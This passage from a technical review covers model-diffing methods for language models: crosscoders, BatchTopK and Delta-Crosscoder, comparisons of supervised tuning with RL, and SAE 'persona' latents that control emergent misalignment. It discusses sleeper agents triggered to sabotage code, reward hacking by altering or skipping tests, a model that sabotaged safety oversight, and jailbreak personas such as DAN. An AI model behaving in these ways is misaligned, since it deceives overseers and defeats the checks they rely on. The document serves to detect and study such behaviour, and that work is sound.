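In the first, which they call complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak direction. Suppose a concept always has strength 6 in the chat model and 2 in the base model. With a squared-error loss, the penalty lowers each strength by λ/2, as it does in a standard SAE. If λ/2 is 1, the strengths become 5 and 1, and the norm ratio rises from 0.83 to 0.90. The concept now counts as chat-only, although it is actually a third as strong in the base model as in the chat model. If its strength in the base model were below 1, the base direction would vanish.

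The other artifact is latent decoupling. Suppose both models represent a concept with the same direction and strength. A crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent, with a penalty of λf(B + C), or with a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that fire together, with penalties of λfB and λfC. The total penalty is the same, so the loss does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

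To detect both problems, they take a chat-only latent and ask how well its chat direction d₂ explains the base model's activations. They find the number β₁ that minimizes

‖β₁fd₂ − h₁‖²

summed over many tokens, and compute β₂ in the same way from the chat model's activations. The ratio β₁/β₂ is near 0 if the latent is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. For example, if the base model has the concept at full strength on 60% of the tokens where the latent fires, and doesn't have it on the rest, the ratio is 0.6.

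They then repeat the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model's activations and on the reconstruction error. If the concept shows up in the error, the cause is shrinkage. If it shows up in the reconstruction, the cause is decoupling, because other latents already represent it.

BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents instead of penalizing their strengths, should reduce both artifacts. It does not directly penalize a direction's length, and two latents that fire together count as two toward the limit, while a shared latent would count as one.

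### How many chat-specific latents survive

Minder and colleagues fitted both kinds of crosscoder to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token, and was trained on an equal mix of web pages and chat transcripts. With the standard penalty, 3,176 latents counted as chat-only, but 2,132 of them failed the scaling test, with ratios above 0.6. With BatchTopK, 134 counted as chat-only and only one failed.

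They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. In the table, "called new" means a norm ratio of at least 0.9, and "false" means a scaling ratio above 0.6. The last column applies a strict version of the scaling test, whatever the norm ratio.

| Models compared | Standard penalty: called new (false) | BatchTopK: called new (false) | BatchTopK: scaling ratios below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
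| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 (2,132) | 134 (1) | 301 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 (1,210) | 97 (13) | 382 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 (1,071) | 17 (2) | 137 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 (235) | 0 (0) | 13 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after further RL | 59 (58) | 0 (0) | 0 |

Chat tuning added few latents by either BatchTopK count. The 134 for Gemma are about 0.2% of its dictionary. But the number depends on the limit set for the scaling ratios. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.6 increases Gemma's count from 301 to 2,035, because many latents are much stronger in the chat model but also present in the base model.

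BatchTopK may also undercount chat-specific latents, because it keeps the latents with the largest combined contribution to both models. A shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model is chosen over a chat-specific one that lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model its own limit on active latents. This produced more chat-only latents, but more of them were decoupling artifacts, and the number that passed the scaling test did not rise.

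### What the surviving latents do

Many of Gemma's 134 chat-only latents have a clear role in conversation. Some respond to requests for a summary, a rewrite or an answer of a certain length. Others fire when the user states something false, leaves out necessary information or asks about the model's own feelings. Several concern refusal, and they distinguish between kinds of refusal that the single refusal direction does not. One fires on "How to build a bomb?" but not on an insult to French people, and another does the reverse. When the first was added while the model answered a question about making cheese, the model said that it couldn't give instructions. Adding the second led it to warn about stereotypes. Both times, it then explained how to make cheese.

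To measure how much of the chat model's behavior the latents account for, Minder and colleagues added the latents' contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from those of the unaltered chat model, using KL divergence. Adding all the latents reduced this gap by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over nine tokens near the start. They also ranked the 3,176 latents with the highest norm ratios. On the early tokens, adding the top half reduced the gap by 50%, and adding the bottom half reduced it by 6%.

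Over whole responses, however, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. A count of latents leaves out this unreconstructed part, which could contain features of its own. The crosscoder seems to capture how a chat model begins its answer much better than how it continues over several paragraphs.

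Part of the reason may be that about 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on the formatting tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's. An independently trained crosscoder for the same two models, fitted without this formatting, had only 265 chat-only latents out of 16,384 (1.6%), compared with 4.3% for Minder and colleagues' crosscoder with the same kind of penalty. They suggest that both the missing formatting and the smaller dictionary contributed to the difference. If the formatting matters, a small omission from the training text can keep a dictionary from capturing much of what chat tuning added.

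### New features and new uses of old ones

A latent can pass the scaling test even if its direction existed before tuning, because the test only covers tokens where the latent fires. In the earlier example, tuning makes a feature for fictional villains active during medical advice. A latent that fires only on the medical advice would have a scaling ratio near 0, because the base model doesn't use the feature there. The latent would count as chat-specific even though its direction is old. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish such feature drift from a new feature.

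The two models seem to share some directions but use them on different text. Of the 109 nearly parallel pairs found with the standard penalty, about 60% fired mostly in different contexts.

The BatchTopK counts are therefore better read as an estimate of how many new uses chat tuning added, some with new directions and some without. To tell which uses have new directions, researchers could look for a close match to each chat-specific direction in a dictionary fitted to the base model on varied text. A match would show that chat tuning reused a direction the base model already had, but failing to find one would be weaker evidence that the feature is new, since dictionaries fitted with different random seeds often disagree about which latents to include.

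### Searching for smaller changes

Chat tuning changes a model's behavior in almost every conversation, but tuning on one narrow subject may change it only slightly and on few tokens, so a latent for the change does little to reduce the joint reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) modifies the crosscoder for narrow tuning.

Their version reserves 20% of the latents for features that both models share and leaves the other 80% for differences. It adds a term to the loss that measures how well the second group predicts the change from one model to the other:

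‖(h₂ − h₁) − (D₂ − D₁)f‖²

Here h₁ and h₂ come from the models before and after the narrow tuning, and the shared latents are set to zero. A small change that would hardly affect the ordinary loss now has its own term.

The text used for fitting also differs. Kassem and colleagues sampled 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half and the tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models on all the answers. These answers made up about 20 million of the 200 million tokens. By default, the rest included the data used to tune the model, where available.

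They tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular unwanted behavior. Two had learned false facts, one concealed a secret word, one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and six gave harmful advice on subjects well beyond the one they were trained on. For each model, they took the three latents with the most extreme norm ratios. They counted a success if adding or removing a latent changed the relevant behavior and the text that most strongly activated that latent fit the behavior.

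Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms. A crosscoder whose only modification was reserving some latents for shared features succeeded on six. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four, though the paper gives both four and five for one of the two versions tested. In the organism with a false belief about baking, for example, the main latent responded to cakes and oven temperatures, and adding it made even the original model endorse the false advice.

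Two controls make this more convincing. When Kassem and colleagues fitted the method to two identical copies of Llama, all the difference latents had norm ratios between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce a false difference. (The ratio is one direction's length divided by the sum of both lengths, so 0.5 again means equal.) They also left out the tuning data for two organisms and found much the same latents, evidently because the tuned model's own answers to ordinary prompts contained enough traces of the behavior.

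That may be easier for these organisms than for a model in commercial use. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that narrow tuning leaves obvious signs of its subject in a model's activations, and that mixing pretraining data into the tuning data largely removes them. It warns that such models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models tuned more broadly. Kassem and colleagues also compared their method with that paper's approach, which reads activation differences without a learned dictionary and lets an AI agent question the model. The two methods did about equally well on most organisms, but the approach without a dictionary did better on the preference for cats.

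### Giving each model its own latents

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) fixed in advance which latents belong to which model. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder has one set of latents that can reconstruct only the first model's activations, another for only the second's, and a shared set. Training doesn't push a private latent to become shared, because the other model's reconstruction error never affects it.

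On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two models, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than flagging a spurious one.

The researchers then compared the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A standard crosscoder found one broad latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The new design found a more exclusive version of it, along with latents for narratives about Taiwan and Hong Kong in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. In a separate comparison, it found a latent that controls whether OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refuses requests on copyright grounds, a difference the researchers had not known about.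 But most of the latents in the private sets had no such meaning, and some of the narrower ones disappeared when the researchers changed the random seed.

All of these are pairs of unrelated models. In preliminary tests on a model and its fine-tuned version, the method produced "mirror features", near-duplicates with one copy in each private set. It may therefore be least reliable on such pairs, which are the ones that matter here. The number of private latents also can't show how much tuning added, because the researchers choose it before training.

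### Supervised tuning and RL on the same problems

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, made the most direct comparison of SFT and RL. They took two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, and tuned one copy of each with SFT and another with RL on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. In SFT, the model learned to imitate a larger Qwen model's full solutions, limited to those with correct answers. In RL, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem and received a reward for each based only on its final answer.

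The two copies improved by similar amounts in mathematics but differed elsewhere. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Mathematics (MATH500) | Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | Science (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 |
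| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |

The researchers first fitted a separate crosscoder to each tuned model and its base. For each latent, they divided the length of the tuned model's direction by the combined length of both models' directions. A ratio of 0.5 means the two directions are equally long, and 0.8 means the tuned model's is four times as long. Most latents were close to 0.5 in every comparison. After SFT, a substantial number exceeded 0.8 and some came close to 1. A smaller but noticeable group was near 0, which suggests SFT had also suppressed features of the base model. After RL, very few latents were near 0 or 1.

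Separate crosscoders can learn different dictionaries, so Shi and colleagues also fitted a single crosscoder to all three models. It has one set of latent strengths and a separate decoder for each model. Each model's share of a latent's total decoder length measures how strongly the latent is attributed to that model. A fully shared latent would have a third in each. The pattern was the same, with many latents strongly attributed to the SFT model and far fewer to the RL model. The separate crosscoders gave a similar result for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper shows these results as histograms and doesn't give counts.

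The result suggests that RL is an easier case for a pretraining dictionary than supervised tuning. If RL mostly reuses features that the base model already has, the dictionary should contain most of the directions it needs. Shi and colleagues also report that at most a few dozen latents account for much of the RL models' improvement outside mathematics, and that amplifying these latents improves the base models too.

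### Why the comparison may exaggerate the difference

Shi and colleagues trained these crosscoders with the standard sparsity penalty and did not apply the scaling test. In Minder and colleagues' five comparisons, between half and nearly all of the latents that looked new under this penalty were false positives. Both tuned models here were compared using the same penalty, but their numbers of false positives could still differ. If SFT changed the strength of many existing features, or the contexts in which they fire, shrinkage and decoupling would make more old concepts look new in the SFT model. The histograms are good evidence that SFT changed the activations more than RL did, but weaker evidence that it created more features.

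SFT was also more intensive than RL. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was 50 times higher, and each SFT example supplied a target for every token of a long solution, whereas RL supplied one grade per solution. Much of the difference could come from how far training moved the model rather than from anything specific to SFT or RL. A fairer test would compare checkpoints whose outputs had moved equally far from the base model's.

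The crosscoder's training text probably favored SFT as well. Half of the 400 million tokens came from solutions to mathematics, science and coding problems by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and the other half from general text. Neither tuned model wrote any of it. The SFT model had learned to imitate worked solutions from a different, larger model, so its output is likely to resemble DeepSeek-R1's. The RL model had developed its own way of writing solutions. If it uses new features mainly while following its own reasoning, this text would contain few examples from which the crosscoder could learn them.

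Shi and colleagues also report that SFT's most distinctive latents appeared early and stayed, while RL's kept changing until late in training. They fitted a new crosscoder at each of five checkpoints and compared the 50 latents with the highest ratios. This result is hard to interpret because, as they warn, separately fitted crosscoders may learn unrelated latents. If almost all of the RL latents have ratios near 0.5, small random variations could also determine which 50 rank highest, so the list would keep changing even if the model's features did not.

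### Whether longer RL would add more

The RL runs were short. Each went through the 47,000 problems once, in about 370 batches of 128, and sampled 376,000 solutions. If each solution is graded only as right or wrong, its grade carries at most one bit of information, so a whole run supplied at most 376,000 bits. SFT supplied far more detailed instruction, with about 94 million target tokens if its solutions averaged 2,000 tokens. It wouldn't be surprising if an RL run this small mainly adjusted what the model had already learned.

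The best evidence on longer training is the last row of Minder and colleagues' table, which compares a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a version that Nvidia trained further with prolonged RL. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no latents specific to the later model and only 22 with scaling ratios below 0.6, compared with 2,035 for chat tuning in Gemma. Half of the crosscoder's text was mathematical reasoning, so its data included the kind of task that RL had improved.

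This suggests that short runs don't fully explain the result. But the comparison covers one small model, which had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model before this RL began, so many of the features that RL might otherwise have had to create could already have been present. The medical version of Gemma also had no chat-only latents by the same count, so a zero isn't unique to RL. Neither study tested RL in which a model acts for hours in a software environment, where it can learn strategies that have no close precedent in its pretraining text. That kind of RL may differ from longer training on problems with checkable answers.

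### When the text never brings out the behavior

These counts cover only the text on which researchers fitted the crosscoder. Suppose a model has learned to sabotage code when a certain phrase appears, but otherwise behaves as before. If the phrase never occurs in the text, both models produce the same activations on every token. The crosscoder then receives the same data as it would from two identical models, so its latents should have norm ratios close to 0.5, as they did when Kassem and colleagues compared Llama with itself. A finding of "no new features" would be correct for that text but would miss the sabotage.

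In less extreme cases, something is more likely to get a latent the more often it appears in the dictionary's training data. In Minder and colleagues' mix of web pages and chats, something that happens in half the conversations has a good chance of getting one, but something found in one conversation in 100,000 probably does not. The chats were also real users' conversations with many different chatbots, so Gemma processed other models' answers rather than its own.

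This is a modest problem for ordinary chat tuning, because refusals, summaries and questions about the model itself are common in the chat data, and the crosscoder found latents for all of them. The finding that chat tuning adds few widely used features is therefore fairly secure for these small models and middle layers. The problem is serious for RL, where a new strategy may appear only in the model's own long solutions. Delta-Crosscoder partly addresses this by using answers from both models, which fits the earlier finding that chat SAEs detected harmful intent better when their data included the model's own responses. But this only works if ordinary prompts bring out some trace of the behavior.

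### Following one dictionary through training

Another approach separates the effect of new text from the effect of new weights. In late 2024, Anthropic researchers led by Trenton Bricken applied it to a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its input. They started with an SAE fitted before the sleeper-agent training. They then trained the SAE further in two steps, introducing the new text in one and the new model in the other, and measured how far each latent's direction turned at each step. Doing this in both orders let them look for latents that turned because of the new model and not just the new text.

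This stage-wise method has an advantage over a crosscoder because every latent has a known starting point in the old dictionary. A latent whose direction hardly changes is evidence that the tuned model still uses the old direction. A large change is more ambiguous, because the latent may still track the same feature, which has itself changed, or may now represent a different one. The method also requires text that contains the trigger. Researchers who built the sleeper agent have such text, but an outside auditor may not.

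Researchers could also compare individual neurons before and after fine-tuning, without a learned dictionary. Because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, each neuron in the tuned model has an obvious counterpart in the original. Comparing neurons directly also prevents the sparsity penalty or random seed used to fit a dictionary from making an old feature look new. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a change in one can show where tuning had an effect without showing which of its roles changed. Comparing neurons' activity also still requires prompts that bring out the behavior.

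## Steering experiments: emergent misalignment and reasoning

Comparing latents before and after fine-tuning can show which ones changed, but not whether they affect the model's behavior. Steering tests this by adding a latent's decoder direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes a response. The strongest success so far for a pretraining dictionary came from steering. Researchers at OpenAI fitted an SAE to a base model and used it to find a handful of latents that control emergent misalignment in fine-tuned versions of that model.

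### Bad advice and broad misbehavior

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The tuned model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Wang and colleagues measured the effect with 44 prompts and a grading model. They counted a response as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

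Their dictionary had 2.1 million latents, with 64 active on each token. They fitted it to the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. It had about 32 times as many latents as the dictionary that represented refusal so diffusely in Gemma-2-2B, and was fitted on about 68 times as much text. It also had to work despite two changes to the model's weights, first from the training that turned the base model into a chat model and then from the fine-tuning on bad advice.

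### From two million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues narrowed down the latents in four steps:

1. They ran the original chat model and nine misaligned versions on the 44 prompts, averaged each latent's activity, and ranked the latents by how much fine-tuning had increased it. They kept the top 1,000.
2. They added each of these latents' directions to the original model at the same strength, 0.4 times the typical size of an activation, and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
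3. They tried 15 strengths for each of the 40 and chose the highest that left at most 10% of responses incoherent. They then kept the ten latents that caused the most misalignment.
4. They subtracted the ten directions from the misaligned models, which reduced the misalignment.

The latent with the strongest effect ranked tenth in the first step. In pretraining text, it fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it fires on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activity distinguished these prompts from ordinary requests with a score of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. Adding its direction made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, so the researchers named the latent "toxic persona". Several of the other nine latents fire on sarcasm, including one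 that fires on long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

This is a real example of feature drift, like the hypothetical villain feature that becomes active during medical advice. The increase in the latent's activity after fine-tuning is a hint of its new role, which can't be inferred from its label.

To test why fine-tuning might strengthen this latent, the researchers also added its direction to the original model and measured the model's loss on the training examples. The loss fell on every set of bad advice and rose on almost every set of good advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore lower the loss by strengthening one existing persona, which makes bad answers more likely in many subjects at once.

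### A signal before the behavior

To find out how much bad data it takes to cause misalignment, Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was bad, or 75% of the code was insecure. But the toxic persona latent became substantially more active with only 5% bad data, even though the tuned models still scored 0% on the misalignment evaluation. One likely reason is that the grader counts a response only if it is clearly malicious, while a latent's average activity can rise slightly on every prompt.

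The latent also responded to reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming solutions that altered the tests, skipped them, or hard-coded the expected answers. This model scored 0% on the main evaluation, but the latent was more active in it than in a model tuned on honest solutions, though less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

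Other evaluations suggest that this was not a false alarm. The reward-hacking model more often sabotaged safety oversight, invented facts about events after its training data ended, and confidently answered questions that required tools it did not have. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o increased the first two behaviors but not the third. A new search among 100 latents found one for deception and one for descriptions of crimes, and steering with either one increased all three behaviors.

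Fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-written answers or code, even correct ones, sometimes produced rambling responses that the evaluation flagged as misaligned. The toxic persona latent was not very active in these models. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect, since the misalignment almost disappeared when they excluded models that were too incoherent. A monitor based on this latent alone would still have missed those responses.

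### Supervised tuning, not reinforcement learning

All of these SAE results, including the one on reward hacking, come from GPT-4o after SFT. The same paper also describes RL experiments on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, but reports no SAE results for them. In one set, graders rewarded models for insecure code or bad advice, and most of them became broadly misaligned. In another, a model in the o3-mini family learned to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks. Studying o3-mini in the same way would presumably have required a new dictionary, since it is a different model from GPT-4o.

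The evidence about personas after RL comes from the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before they answer. Models rewarded for bad advice mentioned characters other than ChatGPT there more often than models rewarded for good advice. These characters included a "bad boy persona" and DAN, a character from a well-known jailbreak. Wang and colleagues suggest that RL could produce such broad misalignment from scores alone because the model already had a representation of it. This makes it plausible that RL works through the same kind of persona, but it does not show that a pretraining dictionary would isolate one after RL.

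### How much the search relied on a known behavior

The procedure requires knowing what the misbehavior looks like, both to choose the prompts for ranking the latents and to grade the tests of those latents. To see how well the ranking works with less information, Wang and colleagues repeated it using 100 examples from each model's own fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. An investigator who read the top 100 labels would therefore have seen all four. Two of the ten final latents were not in the top 1,000.

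This is the best evidence so far that a pretraining dictionary can help someone who doesn't know what to look for. But the ranking averaged over nine models that had the same problem and different training subjects, which would tend to cancel out latents for cars, law or medicine. An investigator with one suspicious model would have more irrelevant labels to read and no evaluation for testing the candidates by steering.

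The researchers consider their case relatively easy for other reasons too. The misbehavior was common, easy for a model to grade and already known. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the activations stayed similar and the misaligned latents were likely to be among those that changed most. They warn that longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

### Persona latents in open models

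In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), Arditi and Chen independently found similar latents in versions of Llama and Qwen. They fitted their SAEs to chat models, so their work is a less strict test of a base-model dictionary than OpenAI's. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues used Arditi and Chen's SAEs, along with public ones for Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026).

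Vetter and colleagues tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful answers and another on good answers in the same field (medicine, law or computer security). Comparing the two copies removes changes caused by the subject alone. They read the labels of the 200 latents that had increased most in each field and the 200 that had decreased most, and selected about 30 per model for steering. About a fifth of these latents caused misalignment in the well-behaved copies.

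The strongest latent was one for jailbreak personas in Gemma 3. Adding its direction made 62% of responses misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. The best latents in Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen reached 35%, 25% and 16%. As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with random latents from the same top 200. These averaged at most 0.2% misalignment at their best steering strengths, while the latents chosen by label averaged 2.2 to 4.6%. The labels therefore helped to find latents that affect misalignment, even though most of the chosen latents had no effect.

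Restoring weakened latents can also reverse the behavior. Strengthening a latent for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced misalignment in Gemma 2's medical version from 27.5% to 1.25%. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a similar result for GPT-4o, where several of the latents that weakened most after training on bad advice relate to helpful assistants. Looking only for new or stronger latents would miss these.

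### Steering and the cause of a change

Steering shows that a model's output depends on a direction. It doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the behavior through that direction. Suppose the strength of a behavior depends on the activation h as the dot product w·h, where w summarizes how the later layers respond. Fine-tuning shifts the average activation by Δ. If the latents' directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the part of the change in behavior that comes through a latent with direction d is

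contribution = (d·Δ)(w·d)

Here d·Δ is how far fine-tuning moved the activation along d, and w·d is how strongly the behavior responds to d. Steering by a fixed amount measures only w·d. Suppose fine-tuning moved the activation by 0.1 along a direction with a response strength of 5, and by 2 along a direction with a response strength of 1. Steering would make the first direction look five times as important, even though it contributed only 0.5 to the change in behavior and the second contributed 2.

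Wang and colleagues partly deal with this problem by ranking latents by how much their activation increased after fine-tuning, then steering with the top-ranked ones. Their ten latents had therefore both changed and affected behavior. But they chose steering strengths to produce the largest effect without too much incoherence, not to match the size of the changes from fine-tuning. A more direct test would subtract exactly the increase in one latent from a misaligned model's activations and measure how much of the misalignment disappears.

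In the open models, Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a latent had changed and how well it steered. Subtracting the latents that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently correct the misaligned versions of those models. These latents could produce misalignment, but evidently did not sustain it in every tuned model.

Searching first for the latents that changed most can also miss one that changed little but has a strong effect. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, have since turned to attribution, which traces particular misaligned responses back to latents.

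### Removing the persona during training

Intervening while a model learns can provide better evidence about what training uses. Nadaf (2026) tried this in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, using the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B and no SAE. Nadaf gave the model identical responses with the speaker described as either reckless or careful, and recorded how the activations differed. Across four unrelated topics, the differences lay largely in the same few directions.

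Fine-tuning normally made 27.7% of the model's responses misaligned. When Nadaf removed those few directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0%, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its responses misaligned.

This supports the view that emergent misalignment uses something the model had before the harmful fine-tuning. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data. The intervention may therefore have prevented broad misalignment by blocking most of what the model would have learned from fine-tuning, not just the part that generalizes. Nadaf also extracted the directions from a chat model, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they came from pretraining or from chat tuning.

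### A base-model direction for backtracking

Reasoning models often backtrack, abandoning one line of reasoning and trying another, typically after writing "Wait". In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of this behavior in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained by distillation. Distillation is a form of SFT in which a model learns to imitate a stronger reasoning model's solutions.

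The researchers had the reasoning model write solutions to 300 prompts and used GPT-4o to mark where it backtracked. They then ran these solutions through both the base model and the reasoning model. In each model, they averaged the activations about 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking began and subtracted the average over all the marked-up reasoning. The two resulting directions, one from each model, had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

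Adding either direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack much more, and the two worked about equally well. Neither caused backtracking in the base model, which had a related representation but did not use it to trigger backtracking. In the formula above, fine-tuning changed w, the way later layers respond, and not only the activation along d.

Such a change could be hard to find with a dictionary at one layer. A latent might have the same activity and label before and after fine-tuning while its effect on the output changes completely. Ranking latents at that layer by their change in activity would miss this latent, although later layers should show some difference. Steering only the base model would also make the latent wrongly appear unrelated to backtracking.

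An SAE may not learn a separate latent for this direction, because SAE training favors latents that are usually off and this direction is active in much of the text. It is active even in places where no backtracking follows, and some backtracking occurs without it. Ward and colleagues found it by comparing labeled examples, not by searching a dictionary. Even a latent that perfectly matched the base model's direction would account for only 0.74², or 55%, of the squared length of the reasoning model's direction. The researchers think the direction is one of several signals that trigger backtracking, and they tested only one reasoning model.

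### A base model with borrowed timing

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a reasoning model's performance they could recover by steering its base model. They first fitted SAEs on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence of its solutions. The SAEs they selected had only 5 to 15 latents, and they treated each latent as a category of reasoning step. These SAEs serve to sort the reasoning model's steps and are not pretraining dictionaries.

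For each category, the researchers then learned a direction to add to the base model. They ran the reasoning model's solutions through both models and found the tokens where their predictions differed. They trained the directions, and a small network that set their strength, to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token at those points.

The resulting hybrid writes one token at a time. If the two models predict the same token, the hybrid uses it. If they disagree, the reasoning model's SAE picks a category, and the hybrid adds that category's direction to the base model, which then chooses the token. The score is

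gap recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning-model accuracy − base accuracy)

Across three mathematics benchmarks, hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for four models trained with RL, while steering only about 5 to 12% of tokens. For four distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of 11%, although their individual results average closer to 8%. The fairest comparison is between three reasoning models built from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. The accuracies below are for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH500, a harder set.

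| Reasoning model | How it was trained | Base accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Reasoning-model accuracy | Gap recovered, GSM8K | Gap recovered, MATH500 | Tokens steered, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% | 60% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-32B | distillation | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% | 15% | 23% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29% | 14% | 23% |

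The researchers conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation also changes the steps themselves. This agrees with the three-model crosscoder comparison, in which RL produced far fewer model-specific latents than SFT. It also fits Ward and colleagues' finding that their direction failed to make the base model backtrack. For the distilled Llama model they studied, the hybrid recovered almost nothing on any benchmark.

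Several controls support the basic method by showing that both the choice of category and the learned directions matter. In two of the RL models, the full hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap on two benchmarks. Choosing a random category at each point reduced this to 20–28%, and using random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model.

Still, the reasoning model is involved in generating every token. It determines where to intervene and which direction to use, and the directions were learned using its predictions as targets. The hybrid shows that the base model can carry out useful steps when another model chooses them, but not that it could solve the problems alone or that a dictionary fitted on web text would have latents for those steps.

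The difference between RL and distillation may have other explanations. The RL models disagreed with their bases on fewer tokens, so there was less to reproduce. A distilled model might use more kinds of step than 15 directions can represent, and Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method of learning directions may work less well for distillation. QwQ-32B was also trained with RL, but its result was close to the distilled model's. It would therefore be risky to assume that a reasoning model mostly reuses old steps just because its training ended with RL.

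### Latents for reasoning or for words like "wait"

Many researchers identify reasoning latents by comparing each latent's activity on worked solutions with its activity on other text. Worked solutions also contain distinctive words and formatting, so a latent that responds to "wait" or "let's break this down" would pass this test. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) checked for such latents in several Gemma and Llama models in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* In each experiment, they selected the 100 latents that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary web text.

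The researchers first inserted a few of the words that most activated each latent into unrelated text. Depending on the experiment, 45 to 90% of the latents became measurably more active. In the main experiments, the effect was large for 23 to 66%. The researchers then had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples for 248 of the remaining latents. It wrote non-reasoning text that activated the latents, and reworded solutions so that the latents stopped firing but the reasoning stayed the same. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning latent.

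One reason may be that sparsity favors simple cues over varied behavior. Ma and colleagues model a reasoning activation as

h = av + bg

where v is a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait", and g is a random vector that stands for everything else about the reasoning, spread over many other directions. Suppose a = 3, b = 10, and g is spread evenly over 400 directions. The cue then supplies only about 8% of the average squared length (9 out of 109), but the rest has a typical size of just 0.5 in each direction. If the sparsity penalty subtracts 1 from every strength and sets anything smaller to zero, the cue survives with a strength of 2. By the researchers' bound, at most about 5% of the rest survives. The dictionary keeps the word and loses most of the reasoning, even if it has a perfect set of directions.

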